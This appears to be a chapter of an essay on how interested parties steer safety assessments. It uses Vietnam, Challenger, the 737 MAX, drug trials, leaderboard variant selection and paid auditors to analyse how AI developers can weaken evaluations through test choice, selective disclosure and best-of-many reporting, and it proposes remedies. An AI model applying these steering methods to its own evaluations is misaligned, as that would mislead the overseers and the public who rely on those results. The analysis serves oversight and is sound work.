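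In September 1967 Carver, by then the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, took a team to Saigon to settle the matter. He cabled that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders". Three days later he gave way. Witnesses disagree about whether Richard Helms, who had succeeded McCone as director, ordered him to. Helms said in 1992 that he did not remember giving such an order, but that he had wanted the question "off the board" and had not cared which figures the two sides chose. At the time, he was in a harder fight with the military over whether bombing North Vietnam was working. Ford suggests he may also have wanted to protect his access to policymakers.

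The November estimate included a warning in its discussion section that the enemy's whole organisation was "of course considerably greater" than the figure for its military force. But the low figures were in the conclusions at the front, where busy readers would find them. A critic of the draft, apparently Adams, identified a subtler problem in comments that the CIA has released. The draft stated that information on the enemy had improved substantially in the past year. He wrote that this was accurate but misleading, because the great improvement had come in 1965 and 1966, and studies from that time had usually given higher numbers.

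On 30 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces launched attacks across South Vietnam. In two days they struck 39 of the 44 provincial capitals and fought their way into the grounds of the American embassy. Ten weeks earlier, General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, had told the National Press Club that the enemy's strength was steadily declining.

The CIA's own conduct is evidence against the idea that the low count caused the surprise. Most of its Vietnam analysts still believed the higher figures, which were right, yet its headquarters also failed to expect the offensive. In December the agency's Saigon station had predicted an all-out effort that would probably decide the direction of the war. Carver passed the prediction to the White House with a note in which he questioned its assumptions, and headquarters analysts expected the enemy to continue its patient strategy.

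Carver continued to defend the compromise, arguing that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive proved the agreed figures roughly right. R. Jack Smith, then the CIA's head of analysis, thought insisting on a higher number based on "spongy" evidence would have been dishonest. Their case is weaker because MACV's officers did not believe their own number. Adams made his charges public in *Harper's* magazine in 1975, and the dispute has since produced a large literature. The historian Edwin Moïse devoted much of a 2017 book to it. When he introduces that book in his guide to the subject, he remarks that he can hardly be considered unbiased.

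The low official count of enemy forces most clearly affected what the administration told the public, by supporting a publicity campaign about progress in the war. Its effect on military decisions is less clear, because the strategy was already in place. The count lost credibility in March 1968, when a general told President Johnson's senior advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. One adviser, Arthur Goldberg, compared the claimed enemy casualties with the official count and saw that almost nobody should be left. "Who, then, are we fighting?" he asked. Anyone with both sets of figures could have noticed the discrepancy a year earlier.

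### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, wrote an appendix on how NASA had estimated the risk.

Feynman found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management. Management's figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

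Past experience did not support such a figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care could bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

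Engineers disagreed with one another, as well as with managers, about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, while their managers said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which supports the more pessimistic estimates.

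NASA also changed what it counted as a failure. Its engineers had not designed the O-rings to erode at all, but on an earlier flight hot gas had burned a third of the way through the depth at which a ring would fail. Officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, whose design has failed even if the bridge is still standing. Civil aviation rules also treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but for the shuttle's main engines NASA ended up counting only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

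The final warning came the night before the launch, when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because the cold would stiffen the rubber. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's management withdrew it over its engineers' objections. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition.

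Challenger is a stronger case than Vietnam because investigators could identify a particular warning, the people who stopped it and the decision that followed. NASA's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure was less important, since no one had to consult it to approve the launch. It is better evidence of the agency's general confidence than of why Challenger flew. Feynman suggested that NASA might have wanted to reassure the government and keep its funding, or that its managers might sincerely have believed the number because they did not communicate with their engineers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* put this more bluntly, reporting that the agency had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense.

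The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued, in a study of the launch decision, that the division between honest engineers and reckless managers is too simple. The engineers had also accepted O-ring damage on flight after flight, following the rules each time, until it seemed normal. If she is right, passing every engineer's opinion upwards would not have been enough, because for years many of those opinions were too optimistic as well.

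Feynman saw no such drift in one part of the programme, the testing of the shuttle's flight software. NASA had a separate group test the software as a sceptical customer would, and it took the errors found at that stage, about six in all, very seriously. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests because they found so few errors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down. The majority staff of the House transportation committee published the fullest account of the aircraft's certification in September 2020.

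The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing for much of the work. American law allows the agency to delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and counter a wrongful activation of MCAS within about four seconds. Yet in a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. According to the committee, several of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the slow response, but none told the agency.

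Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had since redesigned the software to act at lower speeds and with greater force. Each could therefore reach a sensible conclusion about a design that Boeing was no longer using.

Of these cases, the 737 MAX offers the firmest link between a missing fact and an official approval, although other things also went wrong. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The second crash is harder to attribute to ignorance, because after the first, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

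### Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, the United States spent nearly $90 billion building up local security forces, which collapsed within weeks in the summer of 2021. The officers who trained those forces also rated them. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog Congress created in 2008, reported as early as 2010 that the ratings were unreliable and overstated what some units could do. The military replaced the rating system and later relabelled its top category from "independent" to "independent with advisors". More units reached the top category, partly because its requirements had become easier to meet.

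As the war went badly, the American command released less information. In 2017 it began withholding figures on the Afghan forces' casualties and strength that SIGAR had been publishing, and by 2019 it had stopped assessing how many districts each side controlled.

In December 2019 the *Washington Post* published notes, obtained after going to court, from hundreds of interviews that SIGAR had conducted for its studies of the war's lessons. Bob Crowley, an army colonel who had advised the American command on counterinsurgency, told the interviewers that officials had altered every data point to present the best possible picture. Others described similar pressure from Washington. The interviews are valuable because the speakers had taken part in the events, but most were looking back on a failing war and answering interviewers who wanted to know what had gone wrong. The Pentagon denied any intent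 to mislead.

Afghanistan is the weakest example of optimistic assessments simply deceiving decision-makers. SIGAR published its criticisms throughout, so presidents and members of Congress could read the contrary evidence. The optimistic ratings probably made it easier to keep paying for the same training programme, but they do not explain the final collapse. SIGAR later named the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the most important single factor in that collapse. President Biden, who ordered the final withdrawal, had doubted the military's promises of progress for more than a decade.

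### How far such cases can be trusted

People study these episodes because they ended badly. Nobody has collected the optimistic assessments that turned out to be right, or the dissenting memos that turned out to be wrong, so we cannot tell how often official optimism leads to disaster. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and each flight made the managers' optimism look a little more reasonable. Drug research allows a fairer test, because researchers can compare the antidepressant trials that companies published with all the trials they had registered.

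In hindsight, the dissenters also look more reliable than they were. Phillips was right about Long An, but Adams's total of 600,000 was higher than even his CIA colleagues would accept. The analysts who saw the weakness of the South Vietnamese army in 1963 had earlier misjudged Cuba. If decision-makers had always believed the gloomiest analyst, they would have made other mistakes.

Official assessments have erred towards alarm too. In the late 1950s American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed a couple of dozen at most. Team B, a panel of outsiders that reviewed Soviet strength in 1976, also overstated the threat. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. In each case somebody wanted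 something that an alarming assessment would help them get, such as a larger defence budget or support for a war.

So the cases suggest that assessments tend to drift towards the answer that suits the people who control the evidence. They do not establish that officials are always too optimistic. AI developers could gain from errors in either direction. A reassuring finding makes it easier to release a model, while an alarming one can advertise the model's power to investors or help persuade governments to restrict competitors.

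### What AI evaluation shares with these cases and what it lacks

In every case, much of the evidence came from the people whose success was being judged. MACV counted the enemy it was fighting, Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft, and trainers graded their own trainees. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR and Redwood showed that AI evaluation has the same weakness. Krulak's 87 interviews are a close parallel, because a large sample helps little if everyone in it lacks access to the same facts.

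Officials also changed definitions in ways that made results look better. MACV left out the irregulars, NASA stopped counting cracked blades and the command in Kabul relabelled its top grade. AI developers usually write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and can rewrite them when a model comes close to one. Some revisions will be justified, as some of NASA's probably were, but a reader who sees only the latest result cannot tell that the standard has changed.

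Helms, who was neither dishonest nor foolish, may be the most uncomfortable parallel. He gave way on one number partly because he had to work with the military on many other questions. METR described much the same calculation when it explained that it had set a high bar for contesting redactions. Each concession can be reasonable on its own, and the developer can still end up winning most of the arguments.

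AI evaluation also differs from the older cases, sometimes for the better. An outside evaluator can publish its disagreement if its contract allows, whereas Adams needed years to make his public. Evaluators can also run the same test thousands of times, which nobody could do with a war or a shuttle launch. They can no longer repeat the test if the developer withdraws the model, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

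In other respects AI evaluators are worse off. Feynman could compare NASA's claims with nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. There is no such record for the worst harms people fear from AI, so an evaluator who finds a developer's estimate absurdly low has no failure rate to compare it with. The FAA could also ground an aircraft once it accepted that something was wrong, whereas an outside evaluator of an AI model has no comparable power and has to persuade the company that wants to release it.

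## How a developer can steer a conclusion without lying

Krulak's 87 interviews and OpenAI's first transcripts for METR and Redwood could be genuine and still mislead because of how they were selected. Economists and statisticians have worked out how much this kind of selection can mislead. A developer can choose a weak test, publish only some of its results, or report only the best of many attempts.

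### Choosing the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether someone can sway a perfectly rational decision-maker while reporting everything truthfully. In their example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full outcome. Even though the judge knows exactly why the prosecutor chose that investigation, the prosecutor can get twice as many convictions as he would with one that always revealed the truth.

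Their numbers can be applied to AI. Suppose a new system can't be released without an official's approval, and 30 in every 100 systems are safe. She approves a system if she judges from the evidence that it has at least a 50% chance of being safe, so without a test she would refuse them all. The developer wants every system approved. It picks the test but cannot alter or hide the result.

A perfect test would pass the 30 safe systems and fail the 70 unsafe ones, and the official would approve 30. The developer does better with a blunter test. It wants every safe system to pass, since failing one only loses an approval. It also wants as many unsafe systems to pass as possible without making a pass worthless as evidence. That number is 30, or three-sevenths of the unsafe systems. Now 60 systems pass and half of them are safe, so a pass raises the chance of safety from 30% to exactly 50%. The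 official approves all 60. (The model assumes that she approves when the evidence leaves her exactly undecided. If she did not, the developer could make the test very slightly stricter.)

The official knows the test's error rate and the developer's motive, but a pass is still evidence, and once she has it she can do no better than act on it. Yet the test doesn't make her decisions more accurate. If she had refused every system, she would have been right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the developer's test, she is right about the 40 that fail and the 30 safe ones that pass, which is also 70. A perfect test would have made her right about all 100.

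Suppose a share p of all systems are safe, and each system the official approves has at least a chance t of being safe. If the official approves a share q of all systems, then q × t cannot exceed p, so steering can get at most p/t of the developer's systems approved. In the example, that limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The table shows what happens when the official asks for stronger evidence.

| Chance of safety the official requires | Approved with a perfect test | Approved with the developer's best test | Share of those approvals that are unsafe |
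|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 99% | 30% | 30.3% | 1% |

A demanding standard therefore removes most of the developer's advantage, even if the developer still designs the test. In the model, a developer will want no test when the official would approve every system by default. This would happen, for example, if 60 in every 100 systems were safe, and a test could then only reduce the number of approvals.

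Ordinary restrictions on evaluators can make it easier for a dangerous model to pass a test, even if nobody at the company intends this. SecureBio had four days with Astra, and METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023. Under such conditions, a dangerous model whose abilities take weeks of work to bring out passes just as a safe one does. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety, even if there were good reasons for the restrictions.

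The model simplifies real negotiations by assuming that both sides know how many systems are safe and that the developer can set the test's error rate precisely. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by considering a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors were all as cunning as the one in the original example, only half of the people convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so the true rate of guilt could be as low as 20%. A developer that knew only how often officials had approved past systems would be just as unsure how many had been safe. Researchers have tested the theory in laboratory experiments, but *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls the evidence from outside the laboratory "quite sparse". The model shows that a developer can report honestly and still heavily steer the conclusion,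 but not how often this happens.

### Choosing what to disclose

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report whatever he finds, but AI developers run many tests and can withhold some of the results. Whether withholding them helps the developers depends on what outsiders infer when results are missing.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can report or conceal any fact about his product but cannot misreport it. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume the missing fact is very bad. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

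Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses grade averages to explain the reasoning to Stanford students, and it applies equally well to safety scores. Suppose that developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone knows that each developer has a score. If only developers above 90 publish, the silent ones average 45. A developer with 80 does not want outsiders to assume it scored 45, so it publishes too, as does everyone else above 45. The average of those still silent drops to 22.5, so developers above that publish as well. This continues, without any law requiring publication, until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

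Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tries to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business. In his model, outsiders do not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be taken for one who has no news.

Suppose 100 developers would have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 on a safety test. Twenty-five have never run the test and cannot prove that they haven't, while 75 have a result, and both groups have the same spread of scores. A developer with a result publishes it only if it is better than the score outsiders assume for those that publish nothing. That assumed score settles at 33. The 50 developers with results above it publish, and the 25 with results below it do not. The group that publishes nothing then consists of 25 untested developers, who average 50, and 25 tested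 developers with low scores, who average about 17. Together they average 33, so the outsiders' assumption is correct, and no developer with a lower score has a reason to publish.

The general solution comes from setting the threshold T equal to the average score of everyone who is silent. If a share p of developers has no result, that gives

T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)],

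which simplifies to T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p). Surprisingly little doubt is enough to provide cover. If only 4 of the 100 developers have no result, the threshold is still about 17, and 16 of the other 96 can hide a bad one. The honest developers who never ran the test also suffer, since outsiders mark them down from 50 to 17.

Developers can also stay silent for innocent reasons. Smith shows that some withhold their results when publishing would help their rivals. With the same spread of scores, if that harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, every developer scoring below 20 stays silent, even when outsiders know that all of them have results. Outsiders can't distinguish this silence from an attempt to hide an embarrassing score.

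But real managers publish more bad news than these models predict. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. OpenAI made a similar disclosure when it told METR and Redwood how little of the attack their transcripts covered.

AI evaluation is still much closer to Dye's model than to Milgrom's. When a developer is free to say nothing about a test, the public cannot tell a bad result from a test that never took place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers on what their safety policies promised about sharing evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest with 77%, OpenAI got 64% and Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest score was zero. None of the 12 had promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The grades cover written promises rather than conduct, and Anthropic has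 since given up any veto over METR's findings.

### The antidepressant trials that doctors did not see

Measuring how much selective disclosure distorts the evidence requires a complete list of the studies that exist. American drug regulation provides one. Companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which trials they intend to use to support a new drug, including the main outcome they plan to measure, and the agency reviews the results whether or not a journal publishes them.

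For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, then searched the medical literature for the same trials.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
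|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials of 12 antidepressants, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the rate in the FDA's files was 51%. The journals also made the drugs look about 32% more effective than the FDA's data did, with the exaggeration for individual drugs ranging from 11% to 69%. All 12 drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit.

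Turner and colleagues could not establish whether companies had not submitted the disappointing trials or journals had turned them down. The 11 trials in the fourth column are there because the researchers judged that the articles conveyed a positive outcome. If that judgement is right, those trials are a warning for anyone who wants to copy the system for AI, because a bare list of trials would have shown all 11 as published. Only a record of the planned outcome could reveal that the article had departed from it.

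*Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) links these findings to a worry that Robert Rosenthal, one of Turner's co-authors, had raised in 1979. Rosenthal imagined journals filled with the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, while the studies that found nothing sit in researchers' file drawers. This worst case could arise without any researcher acting in bad faith, as long as enough studies were run.

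### Reporting the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer trains 27 variants of a model, all equally good, and tests each of them once. Each score depends partly on luck in which questions came up. If that luck follows the usual bell curve, a score lands more than two standard deviations above the true value only about 2.3% of the time. But with 27 scores, the chance that at least one lands that far above is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%.

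The expected value of the best score is

∫ x × 27 × φ(x) × Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0 standard deviations above the true value.

Here φ(x) is the bell curve's height at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score falls below x. The formula multiplies by 27 because any of the 27 variants could score highest, and Φ(x) to the 26th power is the chance that the other 26 all score below x. Most of the advantage comes from the early attempts. The best of two scores is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations too high, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred only 2.5.

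This calculation assumes that each variant's luck is independent. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so they share much of their luck, and picking the highest scorer gives a smaller advantage. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found that 27 related variants can need the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected advantage shrinks to √(1 − ρ) × 2.0 standard deviations. In one family of models, Yang and Chen put the correlation at 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and at 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects for one of the two tests. Those correlations imply advantages of about 1.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, respectively.

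The number 27 comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, lets visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into a ranking, which became one of the most influential in AI. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were testing many private variants there and publishing the score of only one. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the ranking, and they disclose this in the paper.

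To see how much luck was involved, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that could discard the lower score would have climbed the ranking in both cases, the first time without improving the model.

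The operators accepted some of the recommendations but disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two inconsistent simulation results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. According to the operators' analysis, a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

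Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how noisy the scores are. The top scorer among 50 equally good variants will, on average, score 2.25 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The two identical copies had wider margins of error, around 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation was nearly 11 points, and the best of 27 such scores would be about 21 points too high on average. Luck of this size could easily change a model's rank, but a gain of 100 points would require variants that really differ in quality.

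LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary statistical noise. This does not answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. LMArena's better argument was that private testing helps developers find their best model. When variants do differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

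Even a real lead on a leaderboard may reflect only a narrow ability. The version of Llama 4 that Meta listed on LMArena was not the one it released to the public. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made clear that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they added the public version to the site.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time, but Arena has done neither. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026, still lets developers test several variants anonymously, receive the results in private and withdraw a model before testing ends. But Arena now marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes come in after the model's release.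 It had first promised to do this only where a developer had tested more than 10 models at once. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, and a developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because nobody used them to select the model. But they do not show how many variants the developer tried, and most safety tests have no such stream of new data. A developer that picks the variant with the best refusal score and prints that score in its system card may never test that variant again.

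Picking the highest score overstates the winner's ability even when everyone submits a single model. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of the leaders' 79.2% score. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. They also estimated that 13 models belonged in the leading group.

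### What would make each method harder

The official who approved 60 systems needed somebody other than the developer to control the design of the test. Publishing more results would not have helped her, because the developer had already reported everything. If an evaluator with more time or better access cut the number of unsafe systems that pass from 30 to 15, she would approve 45 systems instead of 60, and each system that passed would have a two-thirds chance of being safe. The developer should still be able to comment on the design, since it may know that some tasks are broken or impossible, but the evaluator must be free to reject its advice.

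The remedy for selective silence is a register of every test that bears on a release. If outsiders could look up which of the 100 developers had run the test, the 25 with bad results could no longer pass as developers that hadn't run it, and the 25 with no results would no longer be suspected of hiding bad ones. Developers would have to enter the question and the main measure before they knew the result, a practice known as preregistration. Otherwise they could change these to suit the result, as apparently happened in the 11 antidepressant articles. An entry need not reveal how the test works, which partly addresses the worry about trade secrets. Somebody would also have to search other sources for tests that developers left out. The hardest part may be deciding what counts as a test, because developers run countless informal ones during training, and a register of them all would be unreadable.

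When a developer has made many attempts, readers need to see every score, not just the number of attempts, because the right correction also depends on how similar the variants were, as Yang and Chen found. If publishing every score would reveal too much about unreleased models, the developer could choose its best variant using one set of questions and have an evaluator test it on another. This requires one more test, but it prevents a lucky score during selection from inflating the published figure.

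None of these measures can replace the others. A developer that registers every test and publishes every attempt may still have chosen tests that dangerous models pass. Once it can no longer hide bad results, it has more to gain from choosing tests that will not produce them.

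## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that lets someone else design the tests can still choose who designs them, and it often pays for the work too. The two powers do the most damage together, because the developer can then reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. It can't do that if it pays but someone else chooses the evaluator. A developer that chooses the evaluator can still pick the one whose methods suit it best, even if someone else pays.

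### How the next contract affects the current one

Suppose an evaluator works on yearly contracts and has a 90% chance of renewal each year. On average, it can expect nine more contracts (0.9/0.1). If an honest but harsh report lowered the chance of the next renewal to 60%, after which the odds returned to normal, the evaluator could expect only six. The report would cost it an average of three years' fees, even if the developer never mentioned it.

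The numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI's statement that payment never depends on the result is only partly reassuring. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that auditors also have to ask whether clients will stop hiring them after an unfavourable report.

The contract an evaluator fears losing may be for work other than evaluation. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud at Enron as a warning for AI. They also worry about evaluators who hope for a job at the company they are testing, or who used to work there and still own its shares. People who leave an AI company often can't sell their shares for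 some time, even if they want to remove the conflict of interest.

Evaluators that charge nothing can still lose support they depend on. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but free computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. Access to unreleased models is even harder to replace, because a nonprofit can look for another donor, but only OpenAI can let it test OpenAI's next model.

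### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories in this experiment chose and paid the private firms that audited them. The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report.

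Audits were priced so low that the safeguards seemed to be failing. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, put 233 of them at random under new rules for two years, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

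- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000.

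Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges placed there | 19% | 14% |
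| Gap between the share of all readings that auditors and colleges found within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found 59% above it. "Just below" in the table means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Real emissions vary too much to fall in that range so often, but an auditor inventing a compliant reading could easily pick a number there. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the particle readings show that some auditors still understated emissions.

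In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from hiring more honest auditors, which makes it hard to argue that an evaluator's good character is enough protection.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also emitting less pollution than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

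The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had consequences. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to release a model, so better evaluators alone might have less effect.

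Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how well random assignment or a central pool would work alone. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The new rules didn't reduce the share of plants that filed no audit in a given year, which was about 30% under both sets of rules.

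Some of the scheme would transfer easily to AI. A second team can rerun a sample of hacking tasks, provided the developer keeps the same model available, which OpenAI did not do after the attack on Hugging Face. But paying evaluators for accuracy requires a trustworthy measurement to check their findings against. Nobody has such a measurement of whether a company's safety practices are good enough, and a bonus for matching a second opinion could just encourage evaluators to agree with one another.

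### Forensic experts who knew which side had hired them

Evaluators may also favour a client even when they aren't thinking about future fees. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, all of the experts scored the same four case files.

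The experts used two standard risk assessments. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hirer made no difference.

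The experimenters assigned experts to the two groups at random and told each group something different, so neither the files nor the lawyers' choice of experts can explain the gap. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that hired experts come to feel part of a team and give more weight to evidence that supports their side. They may not notice this, since the participants still did not see themselves as biased when Murrie and Boccaccini later sent them their scores, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

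In real cases, experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and these 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. The group of 18 is small, but the survey shows how a panel can lean one way before anyone hires it.

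In court, each side can challenge the other's expert, but an AI developer usually hires the only expert. Evaluators may also hold strong views about the dangers of AI, and assigning them at random would not correct a bias that the whole pool shared. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report a warning that evaluators and AI company staff tend to think alike about risk. Kalkar and colleagues want more attention to everyday harms, which is itself a view about what evaluators should look for.

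### The Pentagon's test office

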